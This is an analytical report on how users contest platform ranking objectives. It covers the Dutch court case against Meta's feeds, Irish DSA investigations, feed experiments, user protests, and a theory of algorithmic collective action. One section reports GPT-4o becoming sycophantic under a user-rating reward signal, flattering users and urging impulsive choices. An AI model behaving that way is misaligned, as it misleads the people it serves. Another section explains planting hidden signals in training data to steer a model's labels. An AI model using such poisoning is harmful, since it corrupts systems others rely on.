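The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users. The apps had to keep a user's choice of feed when the user switched sections or reopened the app. Meta also had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page in the Android app, and in the Reels video sections of both platforms. Meta would have to pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

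Meta had argued that any order should apply only until the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to do anything. Meta then asked for more time on appeal, saying that the work affected the core of both systems and required testing, privacy and security checks, and approval from Apple and Google. In an interim ruling on 28 October, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until 31 December, so Meta did not have to change anything before the Dutch election on 29 October. The court accepted that a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks.

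Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original order. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

Shortly before the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, although it said it would contest that finding in full proceedings. The judgment of 10 March therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld both orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court considered the old maximum too weak an incentive, given Meta's finances and how soon the company would reach it. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days and would reach the new one in 100, after which further delay would add no penalty under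 this order.

Bits of Freedom also argued that a small downward arrow beside the "For You" label was too obscure a way to offer the other feed in Instagram's iPhone app, but the court considered this a common symbol for a menu. Bits of Freedom complained, too, that people who chose the non-profiled feed lost important functions of the app. The court did not examine this complaint because no legal claim was attached to it. An operator could therefore keep a user's choice of feed, as the order requires, and still make that feed less pleasant to use.

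After the appeal judgment, a Meta spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with the DSA", according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri writes that a ruling for Bits of Freedom could set a precedent across the EU, while a ruling for Meta might restore the old feeds in the Netherlands. The appeal was still pending on 26 August 2026, and there are no reports of a ruling since.

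That date comes from Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"), which reports that Meta now seems to comply with all the orders. Checking this took months of testing. Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen, so a tester who saw something unexpected could not tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order. Bits of Freedom and Meta are still discussing whether Meta met every order on time.

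The case produced a narrow correction. A court with the power to act heard an objection made on users' behalf and judged it by users' autonomy and freedom of information rather than by engagement. Meta did not have to change the weights in its ranking, but the ranking has less influence on Dutch users who opt out, because the apps no longer keep returning them to it.

### The Irish investigations

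Meta made the changes only in the Netherlands. A change for the whole EU is more likely to come from the European Commission or from Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European base. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and three other organisations complained to the Irish regulator on behalf of an Irish user of Facebook and Instagram.

On 5 May 2026, the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two formal investigations into Meta (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). They examine whether users can select and change their feed through a directly and easily accessible control, as Article 27(3) requires, and whether the apps' design manipulates people away from the non-profiled option, which would breach Article 25(1). The regulator can fine Meta up to 6% of its turnover. Meta denied breaking the law (Brandstätter, *Meta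 under two Irish DSA probes over recommenders, interface design*, 2026).

The complainants had waited about thirteen months for the investigations to begin. In *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, they welcome the decision to investigate but criticise the regulator for telling them little while they waited. The Dutch court made its order within weeks of the lawsuit, but the order covers only the Netherlands. An Irish decision could lead to changes throughout the EU. Until there is one, users outside the Netherlands have the feeds that the Dutch court found unlawful.

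### How many people want a non-profiled feed

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* reports a survey from October and November 2022 on which kind of feed people would prefer. The 6,217 respondents were in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| How the feed would choose posts | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| By what the person has watched or read before | 37.8% |
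| By the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| At random | 19.4% |
| "I don't know" | 24.7% |

About one person in five would choose a random feed over a personalised one, or about one in four of those who expressed a preference. The share varied little between platforms, from 16.1% for the video app Kwai to 20.9% for Facebook. Germans were the most likely to choose the random feed.

The survey could understate or overstate demand. A random feed is an unattractive alternative, and more people might have chosen one ordered by date. But the survey measured only intentions, which people may not act on.

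The survey also does not measure how many people reject engagement as a standard. Respondents who worried about privacy, or who knew more about how recommendations work, were more likely to choose the random feed. Those who thought social media harmed health, democracy or relationships were not significantly more likely to choose it once the analysis controlled for their other attitudes. Many people who chose it may have objected to data collection rather than to what the ranked feed optimises.

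There are few public figures on how many people use a non-profiled feed. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report that 24% of the active American X users they surveyed in 2023 said they used the chronological feed instead of the default algorithmic one. But X offered the two feeds as tabs, so this figure may not apply to an app that hides the option in a menu.

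Low use of the non-profiled feed would be poor evidence that people are content with the ranking. If an app switches people back to the profiled feed whenever they close it, few will be using the non-profiled feed at any moment, even if many prefer it. Even when the option is well designed, each person has to find it and act alone. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* says that platforms explain how their recommendations work in their terms and conditions, which people hardly ever read. It suggests regular reminders instead, along with guidance on changing the settings.

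### What changes when people switch

The largest early test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the default ranking with a newest-first feed for a sample of consenting users. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on the users' political attitudes or on polarisation.

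Switching to a chronological feed would have helped a user who wanted to spend less time on the app, but it would have made the feed's information less reliable for a user who cared about that. The fall in use also suggests why an operator might be reluctant to make such a feed easy to find and keep.

Gauthier and colleagues ran a different kind of test on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table compares participants who switched with those who stayed on their original feed. Changes are in percentage points.

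| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including those who stayed | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
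| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column of results are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Switching the algorithm on made people's views on current issues more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported, hostility between the parties or life satisfaction.

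The accounts that people follow help explain the difference. X's algorithm introduced users to conservative political activists, and some users followed them. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so those activists remained in it after the algorithm was turned off. To undo more of the algorithm's influence, a user who turns it off would also have to review the accounts she follows and decide which she would have chosen herself.

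The experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it themselves, so they may have reacted to the algorithm differently from other users. Seven weeks may also be too short for old effects to fade. The political direction of the change was observed on one platform in one year, and another algorithm could well move people differently or not at all. Even so, the group that switched the algorithm off was about three times as large as the group that switched it on, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed effects of the same size because they had too few participants.

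These experiments also moved individuals to a chronological feed while nearly everyone else kept the ranking. Creators kept writing for the algorithm, so people on the chronological feed read posts partly shaped by other users' rankings. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiment, which could not show what people would post if the incentives changed for everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) examines effects across the whole system and finds that a chronological feed consistently reduces the division of the debate into separate groups, an effect that appears only at that scale. The chronological feed increases engagement in about a third of the months it analyses, so an operator can't assume it always reduces activity.

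### Why people stay on platforms they would rather not exist

Closing an account stops the ranking from directly affecting a user, but it may also cut her off from the people she knows there. How much she loses by leaving therefore depends on whether they leave too.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how much TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students who used them. Economists usually value a product by asking how much a person would have to receive to give it up while everyone else keeps it. But this measure leaves out any harm that a popular product does to people who don't use it, such as social exclusion. The researchers therefore also measured the platforms' value to students with that harm taken into account. The experiments used real incentives to give students a reason to answer honestly.

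The two measures can disagree. Suppose, for example, that 100 students all value an app in the same way, and that zero represents a world in which none of them uses it.

| Situation | Value to one student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | 0 |
| Everyone uses the app | −10 |
| She leaves and everyone else stays | −50 |

A student in this group would have to receive 40 to leave on her own, because leaving would take her from −10 to −50. She would also pay up to 10 for everyone to leave together. The app is worth 4,000 to the group by the usual measure (100 × 40), but its existence leaves them 1,000 worse off (100 × 10). It is still rational for each student to stay as long as the others do.

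In the experiments, the students' welfare on both platforms was positive by the usual measure and negative once the researchers included the harm to non-users. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues write that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. They call such a case a product market trap.

Staying on a platform shows only that a user prefers it to leaving while others stay. This weakens the argument that people who complain about a platform and stay must accept it. It also supports treating very large platforms differently from newspapers.

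However, people can wish that a platform didn't exist without rejecting its metric. A student might dislike Instagram because it makes her compare herself with her classmates, and a better ranking might not help. The findings also cover only college students and two social platforms, so they are weak evidence about a music app, where a listener can move to a rival without losing contact with many friends.

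### How departures can hide dissent

Users who leave can make an operator's figures look better. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 100 users. Eighty are satisfied and spend 60 minutes a day on it. The other twenty reject its standard and spend 20 minutes a day, mostly to keep up with friends. If all twenty close their accounts and nobody else changes their behaviour, average daily use rises from 52 minutes to 60.

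| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Total minutes a day | 5,200 | 4,800 | −8% |
| Mean minutes per user | 52 | 60 | +15% |

An operator that tracks the mean would see a clear improvement, although nobody is watching more than before. A satisfaction survey of all users would be misleading in the same way, because 80% would have said they were satisfied before the departures and 100% would say so afterwards.

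Total viewing time does fall, but it understates the loss because the people who left were light users. A fifth of the users have gone, but they accounted for only a thirteenth of the minutes. If seven new users join and each watches for 60 minutes, the total rises to 5,220 minutes, above where it started, which hides the loss. The number of users would still be down, at 87, but thirteen more would bring it back to 100.

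The operator can reliably see the loss by following the original 100 people, of whom 80 remain, however many newcomers join. It can also keep using mean viewing time if it counts those who left as watching for zero minutes. The mean then falls from 52 to 48 instead of rising to 60. When an operator tests a new ranking on a sample of users and averages only over those still active at the end, a ranking that drives away its critics can win the test.

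When dissatisfied users leave, a model trained on recent behaviour has data only from the satisfied users who remain, so its predictions will increasingly reflect their habits. If the operator later adjusts the system's weights using the same data, the users who left will have no influence on the result.

If the twenty dissenters switch to a chronological feed instead of leaving, the mean on the personalised feed still rises to 60. But the operator knows which feed they refused, and because they are still on the platform, it can compare their viewing before and after the switch and ask them why they switched. The reason matters because only some may have rejected watch time as a measure of success, while others may have wanted privacy or to see everything their friends posted. An operator could also ask people why they are closing their accounts, though by then they have less reason to answer.

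## Collective pressure by users

One user who closes her account or switches to a feed ordered by date barely affects an operator's figures, but a hundred thousand people acting in the same week may well affect them. They can use petitions, votes and complaints to press the operator to change the system's objective. They can also agree on what to like, skip or tag in order to change what the software learns.

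A campaign by users depends on somebody at the company listening. Users can also coordinate their behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to listen, but in a design like X's this can change only the predictions of what users will do, not the weights given to those predictions.

### Facebook's News Feed, 2006

Facebook introduced News Feed on 5 September 2006. Until then, people had to visit a friend's profile to see what was new. News Feed showed changes to a person's profile, such as a new photo or the end of a relationship, on their friends' home pages. Within days, a protest group on the site had about 700,000 members, when Facebook had fewer than ten million users.

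The protesters objected to the exposure and the lack of warning. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, first told them to calm down, then apologised in an open letter on 8 September. Facebook kept the feed but added settings that let people choose which of their actions would appear in it.

Facebook took confidence from its usage figures. David Kirkpatrick's history of the company, *The Facebook Effect* (2010), reports that users viewed 12 billion pages in August 2006 and 22 billion in October. The protest spread through News Feed, which told people when their friends joined the group. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because students went back to university in September and Facebook opened to the general public at the end of that month. Page views also couldn't show whether people minded the exposure, since anyone who did had an extra reason to keep checking what the site was telling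 their friends.

### Facebook's votes, 2009 to 2012

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and the new terms seemed to let it keep using people's content after they had closed their accounts. Users protested, Facebook restored the old terms, and Zuckerberg promised users a say in future changes. Under the new rules, a proposed change that drew more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote. The result would bind Facebook only if more than 30% of active users took part.

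| Vote | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 666,000 | 74% for the new terms | About 60 million |
| June 2012 | About 343,000 | 87% against a new data policy | About 270 million |
| December 2012 | About 669,000 | 88% against changes that included an end to voting | About 300 million |

No vote came near the turnout needed for the result to count, and Facebook adopted its own proposal each time. In December 2012, turnout would have had to be about 450 times higher. Facebook argued that the system had encouraged people to send many comments rather than good ones, and it replaced voting with other ways to ask questions and give feedback.

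Facebook measured turnout, and its rule treated everyone who did not vote as if they had sided with the company. Low turnout is poor evidence of consent, since many people never noticed the vote or did not expect it to matter. The 88% is also poor evidence of what most users thought, because angry people are more likely to vote. Facebook could have found out cheaply by surveying a random sample of a few thousand users, without needing 300 million people to vote.

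Users could vote only on legal documents, not on the ranking weights, so even winning a binding vote would not have changed the feed's objective.

### Instagram's retreat, 2022

In the summer of 2022, Instagram was testing a full-screen feed that resembled TikTok's and showing people more videos from accounts they did not follow. The photographer Tati Bruening petitioned the company to go back to showing photos of friends. Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared the message with their large followings in late July, and more than 200,000 people signed the petition.

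On 28 July Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told the journalist Casey Newton that the company would withdraw the full-screen test and temporarily reduce the share of recommended posts. His reasons were that people were frustrated and that the usage data for the new design was not good. He also said Instagram would increase recommendations again once it got better at them.

AI recommendations did grow after Mosseri's announcement. The day before it, Zuckerberg had told investors that they supplied around 15% of people's feeds and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. In April 2024 he said that they supplied more than half of what people saw on Instagram.

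The petitioners objected to the goal. They wanted an app for keeping up with friends, and better recommendations of strangers' videos would not give them that. Mosseri responded as though they had complained about the quality of the recommendations, so Instagram could end its retreat once it judged that the recommendations had improved.

### GPT-4o learns to flatter

The people who train ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, also choose what to reward. GPT-4o was the language model that most ChatGPT users got by default until August 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets scores from several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their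 relative weights shape the model's answers, much as X's weights shape a feed.

A ChatGPT update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

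For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9.

| | Main signal weighted 3, ratings 1 | Both weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Flattering answer | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The answers and the ratings are the same in both columns. Only the weights differ, and the flattering answer wins in the second.

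The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations had good results, as did a trial with a small number of users that tracked ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

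Users complained, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI monitored use and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the update was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

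In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up and admits it focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the number of complaints or describes how use changed over the weekend. The complaints plainly contributed to the withdrawal, but OpenAI's staff were also watching their own signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the complaints mattered.

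Besides removing the update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before a launch, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users looked good. It also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

### The protest at GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period, because each account lost the older models when it received GPT-5.

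Users filled Reddit with complaints. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes people who had lost a working tool from those who felt the loss personally. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A commenter quoted by Willison relied on the model for creative work and emotional nuance, but accepted that GPT-5 was probably better at coding.

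The next day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and said that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August the model was back for all paying users, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, ties the reversal to customers leaving as well as to complaints. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that Altman later admitted OpenAI had botched the launch.

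The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. The company said that users' feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that people could now choose a friendly style or adjust the model's warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still build on it. GPT-5.1, one of the two models that OpenAI said feedback had shaped, left ChatGPT on 11 March.

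OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and it did not specify in its announcement whether the 0.1% was a share of those users or of all users. If it was a share of all users, and if one user in twenty pays (an illustrative figure), then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day, which is still a small minority. But 0.1% of the roughly 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025 would be 700,000 people, about as many as joined the protest against News Feed.

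### Demands that the proxy may have produced

In April 2025, user complaints corrected a proxy metric at OpenAI. The company had used thumbs-up ratings as a stand-in for good answers, and the model learned to win them by flattering users. The complaints led OpenAI to restore the earlier version and to change what it accepts as evidence that a model is ready.

The August protest is harder to classify because some of the demand for GPT-4o may have come from the same kind of training. Ratings had helped shape the model's manner even before the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the style users had grown attached to as complacent and people-pleasing. If a company trains a model to be liked, some users will probably become attached to it and protest when it is withdrawn. Shortly before GPT-5's release, OpenAI also acknowledged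 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

Dismissing the protesters on these grounds would be unfair. The model they wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and warmth can be valuable without being flattery. Many of their complaints did not depend on the model's manner. People whose way of working broke overnight have a good objection however the model was trained, and so do people who think a company should give notice before it removes something they rely on. Altman accepted this complaint when he called the sudden removal a mistake.

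The checks on a user's rejection of a metric also apply to her attachment to a product. They would test whether she still wants the model after some weeks away from it, and whether she would make a sacrifice to keep it. Many of the protesters were willing to pay, which counts in their favour, although people also pay for things they would prefer to give up. It would be more informative to separate warmth from agreement. If people who chose the friendly style were content with a warm model that still contradicted them, they had wanted warmth. OpenAI's style settings make this comparison possible, but the company has published no results of one.

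### Changing what a model learns

Campaigns work only if the company responds. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies what users can do if it doesn't. In the paper's setup, a fraction of users form a collective and agree on how to alter their data. The company trains on everyone's data as usual, and its model learns a pattern that the collective chose.

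Suppose that freelancers want a job platform to rate their résumés as "highly qualified". They all insert the same rare character, invisible to a human reader, and make sure that their résumés carry that label in the training data. Afterwards, the model should give the label to any résumé with the character in it. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal, and they prove a lower bound on how well it works:

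S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

- **α** is the collective's share of the population.
- **S(α)** is its success, defined as the probability that the model gives the chosen label to a randomly chosen person's data once the signal is added.
- **ξ** (xi) is the largest share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. A rare signal has a small ξ.
- **Δ** (delta) measures the competition from other labels. For data with the signal in it, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the chosen one, before the collective acts. It cannot exceed 1.
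- **ε** (epsilon) measures how far the firm's model is from the best possible one for its data. A perfect model has ε = 0.

Take a platform with a million users, of whom 5,000 join, so α = 0.005. Let the signal occur by chance in at most one résumé in 10,000 (ξ = 0.0001), set Δ at its worst value of 1, and assume a perfect model. Then

S ≥ 1 − (0.995 / 0.005) × 1 × 0.0001 = 1 − 0.0199 ≈ 0.98

Half a percent of the users can therefore be sure of succeeding at least 98% of the time. If they choose a common signal that already appears in 1% of résumés, the same formula gives a negative number, and so guarantees nothing. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

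Users often cannot change the label, so Hardt and colleagues also analyse a strategy in which people add the signal only if their data already carries the label they want. This works less well. If that label has at least a 5% chance for any given résumé, the guarantee in the example drops from 98% to 62%.

A collective may instead want the model to ignore a signal, as in the paper's example of creators who do not want a video's length to affect its ranking. The more informative the signal is, the more people it takes to erase it. Suppose that ignoring length would shift the model's probabilities by one percentage point on average (again an illustrative figure, assuming a perfect model). The bound then guarantees 90% success to a collective of about one user in six, compared with one in a thousand for the planted character. The members also need to know how the labels relate to everything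 except length, which they can estimate only by pooling their data.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times, with different collectives, to tag each résumé with skills from a list of ten. The collective needed fewer than a hundred altered résumés for nearly perfect success when it could change both the text and the label, and a few hundred when it could change only the text. The better the researchers trained the model, the fewer people the collective needed.

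Real groups face difficulties that this experiment leaves out. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points to free-riding. Everyone with the character in their résumé benefits, so each person has a reason to let others do the organising. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that when several groups act on the same system at once, the outcome depends on their sizes and on how far their aims agree.

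For a user who rejects watch time as a standard, the main limit is that the collective changes only the data. Throughout the analysis, the firm keeps the loss function it chose, which defines what counts as an error. In X's formula, a planted signal could raise the predicted chance of a like for a guitar lesson, but it could not lower the weight on viewing time. Even if creators made the model ignore a video's length in its predictions, the ranking would still reward the minutes people spend watching.

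### Boosting what a feed overlooks

In a survey of 100 people reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, by Ekaterina Fedorova, Madeline Kitch and Chara Podimata, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. On TikTok, readers have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors because they believed the app was suppressing them. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata ask when this kind of boosting works.

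The model has a majority of users who like only popular items and a minority who like only niche ones. The system cannot learn every user's opinion of every item, so it keeps the strongest patterns in the ratings and discards those below a limit. The minority's pattern is weak because few people share it, so the system discards it, predicts that nobody wants the niche items, and recommends popular items to the minority, who get nothing from them. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to suppress anything.

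Some of the majority then agree to give one niche item a rating η (eta) instead of their honest zero. The proof covers an item whose fans like nothing else. Two conditions together are enough to guarantee that boosting helps:

1. η must be lower than every majority user's rating of her favourite item. Otherwise the system could mistake people in the collective for fans of the niche item.
2. The boosted pattern must be strong enough to clear the system's limit. The model guarantees this if

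limit < √( min{σ², η²m + s²} − η × √n × V )

Here m is the number of people in the collective, s is the strength of the niche item's pattern before they act, and σ is the strength of the weakest popular pattern. The last term subtracts for overlap with popular tastes, where n is the number of popular items and V is the highest total rating the collective gives to any one of them.

For illustration, take 20,000 readers spread evenly over 100 popular books, each of whom rates one book 5 and the rest 0. Another 20 readers rate only a niche book 5. The popular patterns have a strength of about 71 and the niche pattern about 22. If the limit is 40, the system discards the niche book. Now 1,000 of the majority, ten from each popular book, rate it 2. The right-hand side comes to

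√(4,500 − 2 × 10 × 50) = √3,500 ≈ 59

This figure is above 40, so the 20 readers get their book and everyone else keeps theirs. If only 200 people take part, the figure is about 33 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Other minority readers, whose favourites nobody boosted, gain nothing. A collective would also need to estimate quantities that platforms do not publish, such as the limit, although its plan can provably work despite small errors.

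Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata then simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to pick which two of four young-adult books from 2015 each user had added to their shelf. On a separate test group of 21,310 users, the model got at least one book right 98.8% of the time. But when the options for readers of less popular books included popular ones, it nearly always chose the popular ones.

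The researchers picked ten niche authors as targets and altered the training data to simulate a campaign by 80% of the readers of the most popular books. Each participant shelved one of the target books and interacted with at least one earlier book by a target author. Before the campaign, the model recommended the target books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had shelved them, depending on the author. Afterwards, it recommended them to between 90% and 100%. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. Boosting earlier books by seven authors worked no better than boosting those by one author.

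The improvement is large, but each author had only 10 to 26 such readers in the test, and no real campaign could expect four in five mainstream readers to join. The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work too, but they did not train models to check this.

### When protest raises the engagement figures

Boosting also helps the platform. An operator that wants accurate recommendations gains because more people get books they like. For an "engagement learner", which counts every rating whatever its sign, a campaign by m people adds η × m to the total. In the illustrative example, the total before the campaign is 100,100, and 1,000 people who rate a book 2 instead of 0 add 2,000. The protest therefore raises the operator's measure of success by 2%. Individual objections that count as engagement have the same effect on a smaller scale.

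If users only want a neglected author to find readers, a campaign of extra likes and comments gets them what they want, and the operator has no reason to stop them. The same campaign works against users who reject engagement as a goal, because it increases engagement and gives the operator evidence that the objective is working.

To lower the disputed number, readers would have to withhold activity instead. If the same 1,000 readers stopped rating anything, the total would fall by 5,000, or about 5%. Researchers call this a data strike. Participants lose the use of the service and, as with any exit, others can't tell why they stopped. A strike can add force to a complaint, but the strikers would still have to state publicly which standard they reject.

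The result depends on how the model defines engagement. An advertiser might pay less for insincere clicks, and an operator that surveyed people about individual posts might notice that the campaigners did not enjoy what they were boosting. Those differences would matter only if the operator let them affect its objective.

### When campaigns worked

Campaigns against the operator have succeeded more often than the theory of coordinated data would suggest, though the pattern does not suggest that users have much power. The table counts the two GPT-4o protests separately.

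| Protest | What the operator's evidence showed | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed, 2006 | Use rose | Kept the feed and added privacy settings |
| Facebook votes, 2012 | Turnout was far below 30% | Adopted its own proposals |
| Instagram, 2022 | Use of the new design was weak | Withdrew the test, then resumed the growth of recommendations |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Ratings and trials were good before launch | Restored the old version and promised new tests |
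| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Customers protested and some cancelled | Restored the model for six months |

Users won most when a measure the operator already followed also supported their demand. Instagram's own data was unfavourable to its new design, and OpenAI stood to lose subscribers. When the figures favoured the operator, as with News Feed, users got a smaller concession and the product stayed. The size of the protest explains less of the outcome. About as many people voted against Facebook's changes in December 2012 as had joined the group against News Feed, or slightly fewer, and they won nothing.

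It also helped that users asked for things that already existed. Instagram could end a test, and OpenAI could bring back an old model within days. Instagram had no ready-made version designed for a different goal, and it could have postponed a demand for one much more easily.

The April complaint is the most relevant exception for a user who rejects a metric, because OpenAI withdrew the flattering model even though the measurements had favoured it. But the company's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so users were holding OpenAI to its own standard. They showed that thumbs-up ratings were a bad measure of what the company said it wanted. None of these protests made an operator adopt a goal it did not already profess. Facebook's vote, the only formal share in decisions that users received, had a threshold they could not meet.

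Four cases can suggest this explanation but cannot establish it. They are famous because the protests were large, and a fair test would include the many small protests that companies ignored or quietly gave in to. Facebook or its successor Meta ran the service in three of them. The accounts of why each operator acted come largely from the operators, which have reasons to present a retreat as listening and a refusal as good judgement. Several possible causes also occurred together. In August 2025 OpenAI faced angry users, cancelled subscriptions and a demand that was easy to satisfy, and any one of these might have been enough. The most useful further case would be one in which an operator gave way to users who rejected a change, even though every measure it followed kept rising and its published principles did not address the issue.

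## When the operator or the system controls the means of correction

Instagram and OpenAI yielded to users most readily when the companies' own figures supported what users wanted. This might be the normal pattern, and an argument with four premises could explain why.

1. To correct an objective, users need a channel to the people who set it.
2. The operator owns that channel.
3. The operator judges proposed changes by the disputed metric.
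4. A change that answers the users' objection lowers that metric.

If all four hold, the change fails however many users want it.

The need for a channel is hard to dispute, because users who leave or switch feeds reduce the objective's effect on themselves but leave the weights the same for everyone else. The operator controls the channel only partly. It designs every button and survey in the app and decides who reads the answers, but it does not control the press or the courts, as Meta's court case in Amsterdam showed. Even so, outsiders usually have to go through the operator's staff to change the objective, since the staff must build and test any change they agree to.

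The argument therefore depends mostly on how operators test changes, and on whether the changes users want really do lower the metric.

### A launch rule with a limit on lost visits

Suppose users of a video app object to its use of viewing time to rank videos. A team builds a ranking that gives viewing time less weight and tests it on a sample of users. Their survey ratings rise by 5 points out of 100, but their visits fall by 0.5%. For someone who opened the app ten times a week, that is one fewer visit every twenty weeks. The company's rule is not to launch any change that cuts visits by more than 0.2%, so it rejects the new ranking.

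The table applies the same rule to some other proposals. All the figures are illustrative.

| Proposed change | Survey rating | Visits | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on viewing time | +5 | −0.5% | Rejected |
| The same change, if users loved it | +40 | −0.5% | Rejected |
| A weaker version | +2 | −0.2% | Allowed |
| More autoplay | −3 | +0.2% | Allowed |

Under this rule, no gain in satisfaction can make up for a loss of visits beyond the limit. An operator could set an exchange rate instead. If each survey point were worth 0.15% of visits, the gain of 5 points would be worth 0.75%. The new ranking would launch, and the extra autoplay would not. The operator would still choose the rate, but the decision would depend partly on how much users wanted the change.

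Companies have good reasons to limit how far a change may reduce visits. A small fall can reveal a bug or a slow page, and twenty changes that each reduced visits by 0.2% would together reduce them by nearly 4%. The limit does harm when a change is supposed to reduce use, because the intended result then counts as a fault.

A threshold of 0.2% is plausible for a large service. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports that a new training method raised time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for an earlier method. A team that works for gains of this size would consider a 0.5% loss large.

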